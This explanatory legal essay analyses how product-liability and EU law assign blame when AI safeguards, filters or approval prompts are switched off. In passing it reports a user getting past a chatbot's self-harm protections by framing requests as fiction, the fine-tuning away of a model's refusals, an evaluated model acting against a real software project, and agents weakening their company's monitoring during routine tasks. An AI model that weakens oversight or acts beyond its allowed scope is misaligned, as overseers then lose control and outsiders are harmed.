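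Warnings fail to prevent many accidents. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 100 sets of files a year, at an average cost of $5,000 each. A warning would prevent 40 of these losses, while automatic backups would prevent 90, saving another $250,000 a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, the maker should add backups if they cost less than that. Warnings may prevent fewer than 40 losses, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown.

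A maker that gives no warning can be liable even when someone else has removed the guard. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old immigrant who could not read English, lost his hand in a meat grinder a week after starting work at a supermarket. The manufacturer, Hobart, had built the grinder more than thirty years earlier with a guard riveted on, but the supermarket had removed it. Hobart began putting warnings against removing the guard on new grinders in 1962, at least a year after it sold this one.

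*Robinson* ruled out a claim about the grinder's design, but the New York Court of Appeals held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) that a claim for failure to warn could sometimes still be brought. A federal appeals court then upheld the jury's finding against Hobart, reasoning that someone who can see that a grinder is dangerous may still not know that a guard exists. The court compared a warning to a road sign on a steep hill, where drivers can see the hill but may need to be told about the detour.

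Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, objected that the federal judges had let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident, although Liriano could not have read one in English. Both were practising lawyers, and Bowbeer worked for the manufacturer 3M, but the objection is serious.

Under the federal court's reasoning, a dialog for switching off approval prompts should name a safer way to do the same work. An experienced developer learns little from "This mode can delete your files." A more useful message would be "Auto mode also removes most prompts, and still checks for dangerous commands," because it identifies the safer option.

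Disclaimers protect makers even less than warnings do when someone is physically hurt. Under the *Restatement*, a contract term cannot bar an otherwise valid claim for injury caused by a new product. The rule exists because buyers rarely read or negotiate such terms, and because a manufacturer that could disclaim liability would have little reason to make its products safer.

Businesses have more freedom to divide financial losses between themselves. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, presumes that limiting damages is unfair when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial. A software firm that accepts the risk of lost files in return for a lower price may well have to bear that loss, but the same clause would do little to limit a claim by the family of someone who died.

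### Customers who choose to go without

Thomas Built Buses offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra. The Huntington Coach Corporation turned it down because the alarm was loud and neighbours near its bus yard were already complaining about noise. Its president, who had worked there for over thirty years, told drivers to be careful and sound the horn before reversing. One of the new buses, bought without the alarm, later reversed into Concetta Scarangella, another driver, and severely injured her.

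In the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the court rejected her claim that the alarm should have been standard. The New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* sets out the three conditions under which a product is not defective for lack of an optional safeguard:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the safeguard is available.
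2. There are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without it.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for the use it has in mind.

When all three conditions hold, the buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer. Huntington, unlike Thomas, knew the yard, the drivers and the neighbours.

Suppose a chatbot has a self-harm filter that customers can turn off. A crisis-line charity wants to turn it off so that trainees can practise on realistic simulated callers, which the filter blocks. A 15-year-old turns off the same filter in her own account.

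| Condition | The charity | The teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the product and the safeguard | Met, if its staff have tested the chatbot both ways | Not met. She knows the filter exists, but not how the chatbot may behave over weeks without it |
| Normal uses are reasonably safe without it | Met, because supervised training is such a use | Arguable. The charity's use may satisfy the wording, but a court might look at how teenagers use the product |
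| Can weigh the benefits and risks | Met, because it chooses the trainees and can stop a session | Not met, especially if she is already thinking about harming herself |

The maker would probably have a defence against a claim about the charity's decision but not against one about the teenager's, even if both had the same button and the same warning. The test concerns safeguards that a buyer declines to add, so it best fits a filter that is off until a customer asks for it. If the charity got the chatbot with the filter on and switched it off, a New York court might apply *Lopez* instead.

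In New York, a manufacturer can raise the *Scarangella* defence even when the buyer rents the product to the public. A rental company had bought loaders for about $22,000 each without an optional door kit costing $800 to $1,000. Elias Fasolas rented one, and a small tree came through the open cab and killed him. The lower courts held that the defence did not cover sales to rental companies, but the New York Court of Appeals disagreed and ordered a new trial. A rental company may know its customers, ask what work they plan and refuse unsuitable ones, so a jury has to consider how well placed the company was to judge the risk.

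A deployer that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model is in much the same position. The developer has a better argument for letting the deployer choose the filters if the deployer checks who its users are and what they want, but a weak one if anyone can sign up with an email address.

The person who buys from such a customer may never have had a choice. In a case published by the New York State Courts, a dealer ordered a tractor without the standard structure that protects the driver in a rollover, then sold it to a man who later died. An appeal court revived the claim that the tractor's design was defective.

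### How juries have divided the blame

*Benavides* concerned a crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot, travelling at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said the driver, George McGee, had overridden the car's control of its speed by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's 33 per cent share about $42.6 million. If the jury had given Tesla only 5 per cent of the blame, its share would have been about $6.5 million. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, did not depend on Tesla's percentage of the blame. They fell on Tesla alone and make up 82 per cent of what it owes.

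In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court hearing Tesla's appeal to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that Florida law sets that limit and that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would help Tesla only if the court calculates it from Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, not the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Three times the full compensation is $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

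Juries have divided the blame very differently in cases about missing or defeated safeguards.

| Case | What happened to the safeguard | Makers and sellers | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | The employer cut a hole in it | 40% | Employer 60% | Claim dismissed on appeal |
| *Liriano* | The employer removed it | 5% | Employer 95%; a later jury gave the worker one-third of the responsibility | Finding against the maker upheld |
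| *Hoover* | The owner threw it away after it broke | 67% | Owner 30%, borrower 3% | Upheld |
| *Fasolas* | The rental company did not buy it | 50% | Rental company 50% | New trial ordered |
| *Benavides* | The driver overrode the speed control | 33% | Driver 67% | Appeal pending |

The five cases are too few and too unusual to predict what a jury would do with an AI product. But they show that a jury can put most of the blame on the person who defeated a safeguard and still leave the maker owing large damages. They also show that a verdict may be overturned on appeal, particularly where the safeguard worked well until somebody destroyed it.

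### Lawsuits against AI companies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

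On this reasoning, product law can cover a claim about safety defaults, such as that the app should have started with a filter on for a 14-year-old, because the claim is about design. The ruling decided only that the claims could proceed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her, so no jury decided whether the missing protections were defects.

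The product in *Raine v. OpenAI* did have protections. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide after he said he was writing a story, an approach they say ChatGPT itself had suggested. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

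These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings. If the parents are right about the story, the case looks more like *Lopez*, where the manufacturer had provided for the guard's removal, than like *Robinson*, where the customer cut through it. A protection that disappears when a user mentions fiction is in effect an opt-out with no check of age or purpose. If OpenAI is right that he repeatedly ignored clear warnings, it can rely on reasoning like *Hood*'s. But Hood was an adult using a saw, and a warning to seek help may have little effect on a suicidal 16-year-old.

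Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI concerns a victim who never changed a setting. She alleges that Grok made sexualized images of her at other users' request, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14, and continued after she objected. She sued in New York in January 2026, claiming among other things that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI responded with its own suit in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to sue there.

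St. Clair had an account on X, so xAI could at least argue that she had agreed to terms about where to sue. Agreeing to those terms would not mean she had consented to strangers undressing her in pictures, and someone without an account would not have agreed to any terms. The other users may be liable for what they requested, but that does not settle her claim that xAI should have stopped users from turning the protection off.

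Two state attorneys general also sued Elon Musk's companies in 2026, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, Scripps News reported. If that is proved, the resulting nudity will be hard to describe as misuse, because the company would have supplied a named setting for it. The claims in these suits and in the state complaints of October 2026 are accusations until a court rules on them.

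A user's acknowledgement is a particularly weak defense when a state sues, because the state never agreed to it. Attorneys general can usually seek penalties and court orders on the public's behalf. The US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's agreement to arbitrate disputes did not bind a federal agency that sued over his treatment. A company defending its defaults against a state would have to show that they were reasonable and that it described them honestly.

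### When a maker's own figures count against it

A manufacturer must design for unintended uses that it could reasonably foresee. Makers count how often people switch protections off, and a plaintiff's lawyer can usually demand those counts. If a company knows that a quarter of its users' sessions start with approval prompts off, it would struggle to convince a jury that it didn't expect people to work that way.

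A low opt-out rate can help the maker. The judges in *Hood* noted that thousands of people had bought the saw, but Hood had found only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier. They concluded that most customers left the guards on and that the warnings worked. The maker of an AI product could make the same argument if only one customer in 10,000 switched off a filter.

Suppose instead that people run a coding agent a million times a year, 250,000 of those times with the prompts off. One in 50,000 of these unprotected sessions destroys files worth $20,000, which makes five losses, or $100,000 a year. Automatic backups would cost $30,000 and prevent 80 per cent of the damage, saving $80,000, so leaving them out fails Hand's test. Most of these numbers come from the maker's own logs. If only one session in a thousand had run without prompts, the expected loss would have been $400 a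 year, and the maker would not have been negligent under the test for leaving out backups.

A maker can foresee a modification and still avoid liability. Reed-Prentice knew how its customer was altering the gate but won because the customer had destroyed a working guard. The figures are most damaging to a maker that supplied the switch itself or said nothing about a danger it knew users were creating. Hobart had learned over the years that customers were forcing the guards off its grinders, which helped support the claim that it should have warned people.

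It would be a mistake for a company to avoid counting opt-outs to reduce its legal risk, because liability also depends on what a manufacturer should have known, and a company without records cannot show that its protection works. In US federal courts, if a maker adds a safer default after an accident, the plaintiff generally cannot use the change to prove that the old design was defective. Courts may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that. This rule does not protect opt-out counts from before the accident.

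It matters when the maker learned of a weakness in its safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam Raine had died that April, so the statement does not by itself prove that the company knew of the weakness while he was using ChatGPT. Internal tests from the previous winter, if they exist, could prove that it did. For anyone harmed after August 2025, the statement would be enough to show that OpenAI knew.

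### Missing filters as evidence of what the maker wanted

Copyright law has dealt with the related question of when a company that leaves out a filter becomes responsible for what its users copy. Grokster distributed free file-sharing software, which people used mainly to copy music and films. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held in *MGM v. Grokster* that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement.

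The Court found several signs of that aim. Grokster had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal copying. The more people used Grokster's software, the more it earned from advertising. It had also not tried to develop a filter. But the Court said in a footnote that if a product has substantial lawful uses, failing to filter is not enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

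The Court narrowed this kind of liability further in 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after being told repeatedly that those customers were infringing copyright, and a jury had awarded $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. Plaintiffs can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

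The maker of an image generator is therefore in a fairly strong legal position if it has merely left out a copyright filter. Its position weakens if it advertises that users can generate any film character, or builds a mode for doing so. Including an optional filter would help the maker's case only if it did not urge users in its marketing to switch the filter off.

*Grokster* and *Cox* concern responsibility for other people's copyright infringement. A person injured by a badly designed product does not have to prove that the maker meant to hurt her, so a company would be wrong to treat *Cox* as permission to leave out safety filters.

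### Who should pay for misuse

During the Second World War, pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the wheels after landing, which dropped the plane onto the runway. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the wheels and the wing flaps were nearly identical and next to each other. Giving the controls different shapes solved the problem, and was far easier than getting thousands of tired pilots to concentrate.

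The same reasoning supports making manufacturers pay for careless misuse. Some users will always be inattentive, and a designer can deal with their mistake once for everybody. Liability also leaves the manufacturer free to keep selling a product that does more good than harm. If a tool with 10 million users causes $20 million of accidental damage a year, the manufacturer can cover it by adding $2 to the annual price. Any safety improvement that costs less than the damage it prevents will save the manufacturer money.

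Malice is different on this view because a user can simply choose not to act maliciously, whereas the maker has to anticipate an opponent who adapts to each new obstacle. A single attack could also do enough damage to bankrupt a company whose product benefits nearly everyone. It therefore seems fairer and cheaper to make the malicious user pay.

But that division overlooks opportunistic misusers. The fall in Grok's sexualized images after X restricted the tool suggests that a maker can often deter them at little cost. Malicious users also can't always pay the damages they owe. If a user owes a victim $5 million but has few assets, holding only the user liable leaves the victim with most of the loss.

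Making the maker pay for all harm can shut down products that do more good than harm, because makers receive only part of the benefit of what they sell. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to the public, earns its developer $20 million and leads to $30 million of harm. Society gains $70 million on balance, but a developer charged for all the harm would lose $10 million and close the service unless it could raise its prices enough to cover the loss.

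Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers of the most advanced models choose to be inspected by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over its users' misuse, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by making certification easier.

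Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for a central regulator, and that companies would accept more oversight than they do now if it offered them protection from liability. A certificate could cover things that courts rarely examine until after an accident, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its rules and whether anyone monitors for illicit requests. It would also give developers a standard they know in advance, instead of leaving them to an unpredictable jury.

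A victim would get nothing from the developer under this trade, however good the certificate. If a certified model helps a penniless fraudster empty someone's savings account, the victim bears the loss. Much would also depend on who decides what counts as misuse. OpenAI has applied that word to a boy's use of its chatbot to talk about his own death, and a broad definition would cover many of the cases in which a safer default might have helped. Requiring certified developers to carry insurance for victims would partly address the lack of compensation, but it would make the protection less attractive to developers.

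Both approaches assume that one can tell whose conduct caused the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often get this wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the human nearest to a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation.

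A developer who has answered fifty harmless approval prompts may approve a fifty-first that allows a deletion, and the log then records him as the person who authorized it. If he turns the prompts off because he can't keep up with them, the log records that as his decision too. Neither entry shows that the maker decided how many prompts he would see and what information they would contain.

The person closest to the harm is sometimes responsible for it rather than a scapegoat. Hood removed the guards from his own saw after reading that he should not, and no one was in a better position to prevent his injury. If the law excused everyone who works with automated tools, a contractor would have less reason to back up the only copy of a client's records before giving an agent access to them.

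Comparative fault lets a jury consider both possibilities if it hears how much each person could see, stop or undo. A contractor who chose the bypass mode, read what it did and ignored a one-click backup had a great deal of control. A trainee who inherited a laptop with the prompts already off had almost none, even if the session that destroyed the records ran under her name.

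## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and users

A cleaning company builds an assistant that its staff can consult on their phones. The developer of the underlying model ships it with a filter that blocks advice about hazardous chemicals. The filter also blocks ordinary questions about bleach and limescale remover, so the company asks the developer for permission to switch it off. The developer confirms that the company exists, accepts its stated purpose and approves the request. Months later, a new cleaner asks the assistant how to remove a stain from the tiles in a swimming pool's changing room. It recommends a bleach product followed by an acidic one. Together they give off chlorine gas, and a swimmer who breathes it in spends a week in hospital. Her losses come to €90,000.

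The swimmer has never heard of the assistant. The other three parties in this invented case each had a chance to prevent her injury.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it may owe her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The purpose on the application and, if it ran tests, how often the unfiltered model recommends dangerous mixtures | Offer a narrower filter that blocks only advice to combine incompatible products | Compensation, if the model was defective or the developer was careless |
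| Cleaning company | That untrained staff would use the assistant close to the public | Check answers against a list of products that nobody should mix, and train its staff | Compensation for its own carelessness, and usually for its cleaner's |
| Cleaner | The warning on the bottle, if he read it | Follow the label, or ask a supervisor | Compensation if he was careless, though he may be unable to pay |

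The cleaner did not opt out and may not know the filter exists, so his employer's acknowledgement is no evidence of what he understood.

As part of the approval process, the developer read an application that described an assistant for cleaning staff. The swimmer's lawyer will ask why it did not enquire about their training. If the company had used an ordinary switch instead, the developer could say it knew nothing about this customer. Gated access lets a developer turn away the riskiest customers, but makes it harder to claim ignorance about those it accepts.

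The developer also knows what its filter blocked. If one in 500 blocked answers would have recommended a dangerous mixture, the company needs to know that before it decides to go without the filter. The cleaners need that information turned into an instruction they can follow, such as never to combine two products on the assistant's advice.

### The main laws and their dates

Several of the laws relevant to such a case are new, and some do not apply yet. The EU AI Act dates below come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

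| Law | Effect on defaults and opt-outs | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Removes the defence that an AI acted on its own | From 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Requires break reminders by default for children who use companion chatbots | From 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes manufacturers of defective software pay for certain harm, whatever their contracts say | To products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
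| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Can make a company that heavily modifies a model responsible for it | From 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Can make a customer that modifies or repurposes a system responsible for it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Requires secure default settings, and an opt-out from automatic security updates | From 11 December 2027 |
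| US AI LEAD Act | Would create federal product liability for AI | Only a proposal |

### No defence that the AI acted alone

If the pool were in California, AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) would bar a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in defense that it caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers the developer, the cleaning company and the cleaner, so none of them could deny responsibility by saying that the assistant came up with the mixture by itself.

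Under California's prohibition on the autonomous AI defence, defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition does not itself make anyone liable, and a plaintiff would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

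The developer cannot argue that the model chose this mixture and the developer did not. It can argue that nobody could have predicted the model would recommend the mixture, which can sound much the same but is an argument about foreseeability. The developer would need evidence for that, such as tests in which the unfiltered model answered thousands of cleaning questions safely. If it approved the opt-out without running any tests, it would have little evidence to offer.

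Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle a question US courts now decide case by case. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. A deployer that substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it, could be liable as if it were the developer. The cleaning company could argue that it modified nothing and only used an option the developer had supplied and approved.

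### Product liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It covers software, including software used over the internet. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

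The cleaning company became a manufacturer by building the assistant for its own use. The developer made the model, which is a component of the assistant. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the swimmer can claim against both companies, and either may have to pay the full amount.

The developer might argue that the model was safe when sold and became dangerous only when the deployer turned off the filter. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But it loses this defence if the defect is due to software, or to a substantial modification, within its control. Control includes changes that someone else makes with the manufacturer's authorization. A developer that approved the opt-out may therefore have lost this defence.

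The developer would still have another defense, because the maker of a component is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer would say that the cleaning company asked for a model without the filter and designed an assistant without a replacement for it. The company would answer that a model that recommends mixing bleach with acid is unsafe in any product. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.

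The outcome could differ if the company had downloaded the weights and trained away the model's refusals without permission. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. This resembles New York's rule for a customer who destroys a working guard. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it and it changes or increases the danger. A developer that supplies an off switch has presumably foreseen its use, so switching the filter off would probably not be a substantial modification.

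The European rules also divide the cost differently from comparative fault. Suppose a court finds the developer 20 per cent at fault, the company 50 per cent and the cleaner 30 per cent. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe €18,000 of the €90,000. In the EU, if the model was defective, the swimmer could collect the whole €90,000 from the developer, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. The developer would then have to recover what it could from the others.

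The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation. Suppose a man turns off the same filter on his own phone, reads and acknowledges a warning about dangerous mixtures, and is then poisoned by the gas from one while cleaning his bathroom. His acknowledgement is not a waiver, because the directive does not let a contract limit or exclude liability towards an injured person, but it is evidence that he was careless. The manufacturer still could not rely on the warning alone. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children.

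If the cleaner had asked for a way to gas the swimmers, the developer would argue that its product was not defective, since the recitals describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The cleaner's malice would matter when the court decided whether the product was safe enough, but if the court found a defect anyway, that malice would not reduce the damages the developer owed.

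Many victims of AI misuse will receive no compensation under this law. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for data they use professionally. If a contractor's coding agent destroyed a client's business records, the client would have to rely on her contract or on national law. An invasion of privacy alone does not qualify either, so a woman whose photograph a stranger sexualized with AI would need to show further harm, such as a medically recognized psychological injury.

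Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this. A developer that approved an opt-out may therefore face this presumption if it cannot or will not produce the application for it.

Products marketed before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules. But according to the recitals, a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly supplied at that time. A chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 could therefore come under the new directive after a substantial update in 2027.

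### When a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act deals with safety duties and penalties rather than compensation. Most of its duties for AI systems fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Under the current rule, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer takes over as provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

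The Act does not list cleaning advice as a high-risk use, so Article 25 would not affect the company's assistant. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a recruitment system, even if it had not changed any filters.

For a system that is already high-risk, switching off a safeguard can be enough. A modification is substantial if the provider's original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements, did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, lists reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. (The paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that received support or input from several members, including Microsoft.)

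Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how much their assessment covers. Suppose a recruitment tool has a check that warns when the tool rejects far more women than men. If the vendor assessed the tool both with and without the check, a customer who turns the check off has made a foreseen change, and the vendor remains the provider. If the vendor assessed it only with the check on, turning the check off may make the customer the provider and require a new assessment. A vendor can therefore save itself work and leave customers with more of the legal risk by assessing only the default. It should at least disclose this risk beside the switch, because few people would expect a menu setting to change who has to comply with the Act.

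When a customer takes over the original provider's role, the original provider must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer can easily include such a statement, so a deployer should check for it before building anything in recruitment, education or another listed field.

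The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not specify what kind of modification creates a new model. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

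That is an enormous amount. A common estimate of training compute, in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP), is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are fragments of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. Someone who removes its refusals by training it on 10 million tokens uses 6 × 10¹⁸. To reach the threshold, he would have to use about 1.7 million times as much.

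He could still meet the broader test if removing the refusals significantly changed the model's systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider as exceptional and explains this using only the compute threshold. Neither document is legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Developers do not get similar credit for adding safeguards. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models counts as posing systemic risk, and the Commission will not exempt it because of existing or planned mitigations. This makes sense when people can remove a model's protections, but it is odd that the developer's duties stay the same however many safeguards it ships, while someone who removes them usually acquires no duties.

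Someone who removes a model's safeguards and releases the modified model will often fall outside the Product Liability Directive as well, because it does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the modified model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects.

### Laws that fix the starting position

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply digital products with a secure default configuration and a way to reset them to their original state, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Automatic security updates, where appropriate, must be on by default, with a clear and easy-to-use opt-out. The Act covers software that people install, such as a coding agent, but generally not a chatbot they use only through a website.

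This is a legally required safety default that owners can switch off, and the legislators limited how difficult opting out can be. An owner can have good reasons to refuse an update, for instance if it might interrupt a machine in the middle of a job. The legislators did not require an acknowledgement either. However, the directive's recitals give negligent failure to install an update as an example of fault that can reduce an injured person's compensation.

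Suppose a homeowner turns off updates on a robot mower. A hacker later exploits a flaw that a missed update would have fixed, and the mower injures a neighbour's child. The manufacturer is not liable for an update that it supplied but the owner did not install. But if the mower already had the flaw when the manufacturer sold it, the child's family can argue that it was defective from the start. If that argument succeeds, neither the hacker's attack nor the homeowner's opt-out would reduce the child's compensation.

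A breach of one law can also support a claim under the other. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a manufacturer that ships an insecure default in breach of the Cyber Resilience Act may therefore have to rebut that presumption in a compensation case.

Some US states require certain design features by law to protect children. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for social conversation. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the child. People injured by a violation can sue.

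New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars social media platforms from showing under-18s feeds that an algorithm selects using their data, or sending them overnight notifications about those feeds, unless a parent consents. The main duties begin 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. This is gated access controlled by the parent, so a teenager could not change the setting by clicking "I understand".

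### Contracts that reward keeping a filter on

Companies already use money to influence each other's safety settings. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over the output of its AI services, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements. To receive this protection, called an indemnity, customers who build their own products on Microsoft's models have to meet certain conditions. For products that generate text, these have included using Microsoft's filters to block protected material and jailbreak attempts, instructing the model not to infringe copyright, and testing the product.

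The condition makes the person who chooses the setting bear its cost. A hypothetical publisher of study guides loses $3,000 of work a year because the filter wrongly blocks text. Without the filter, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of a copyright claim that costs $500,000, an expected loss of $5,000. For simplicity, this example treats the risk as zero with the filter on. If Microsoft paid whether or not the filter was on, the publisher would save $3,000 a year by turning it off, and Microsoft would bear the $5,000 expected loss. Under the condition, the publisher would bear that loss itself, so it does better to leave the filter on.

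This works even if nobody feels warned, unlike an acknowledgement, as long as someone at the company has read the contract and compared the costs. It should have little effect on an individual user who does not expect a lawsuit. The publisher also needs a log showing that the filter was on for the disputed page, because Foundry lets deployers override it for a single request.

A novelist whose text appears in a study guide can sue the publisher regardless of the publisher's arrangement with Microsoft. She never agreed to that arrangement, which only determines whether the publisher or Microsoft pays her claim.

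The cleaning company's contract might likewise require it to reimburse the developer for any compensation paid for harm from unfiltered answers. If the developer has to pay the swimmer €90,000, it can claim the money back from the company. If the company has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss, so the clause doesn't put the swimmer's compensation at risk.

The Product Liability Directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm. A start-up that sells a chemical-safety filter could then supply a large developer without fearing that one accident would ruin it. The injured person could still claim against both companies.

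A contract can also assign work before anyone is hurt. The developer and the cleaning company could agree who tests the assistant without the filter, who trains the staff, where the cleaners report a dangerous answer, and when the approval expires. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs.

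### Safeguards that an evaluator turns off

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a model with its cybersecurity safeguards off, and the model acted against a real software project. Evaluators have one of the best reasons to opt out of safeguards, because a filter that blocks attacks would hide the ability they are trying to measure. They should also understand the risk better than almost any other customer.

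The decision to turn off the safeguards is therefore easy to defend, but the harder issue is what the evaluator put in their place. Evaluators can run a model without an internet connection, limit it to an approved list of sites, or have it monitored by someone who can stop it. The developer that supplies the model without safeguards can make such measures a condition of access. The people who maintain an outside software project can neither take these measures nor require them, and an agreement between the developer and the evaluator does not amount to their consent.

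Under Learned Hand's formula, an evaluator does not always have to cut a model's internet connection. Suppose a round of tests has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outsider $200,000 of harm, an expected loss of $2,000. The evaluator would not have to build a convincing imitation of the internet if doing so cost $50,000. A list of approved sites that cost $1,000 to set up and prevented most of the loss would be worth having, unless it made the test too unrealistic to be useful. After the July incident, any evaluator that leaves a model connected will find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen such an attack.

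If a private testing company were sued in California, AB 316 would bar it from arguing that the model acted alone, because the company used the model. Schnurr notes that the EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act has rules that allow real-world tests of high-risk systems, but there seem to be none for general-purpose models. An evaluator in the EU could therefore be unsure whether a test with live internet access was exempt.

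### When nobody chose to turn off a protection

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. No person had clearly opted out, because asking an agent to finish a routine task is not a decision to do without monitoring. An agent also cannot accept responsibility or pay damages.

The log of such an event could still look like an opt-out, because it would show a changed setting under an employee's name. Investigators should check whether the instruction mentioned the monitoring. If it did not, the log entry is weak evidence of what the employee intended. The company was better placed to prevent the change, since it decided whether its agents could alter the settings.

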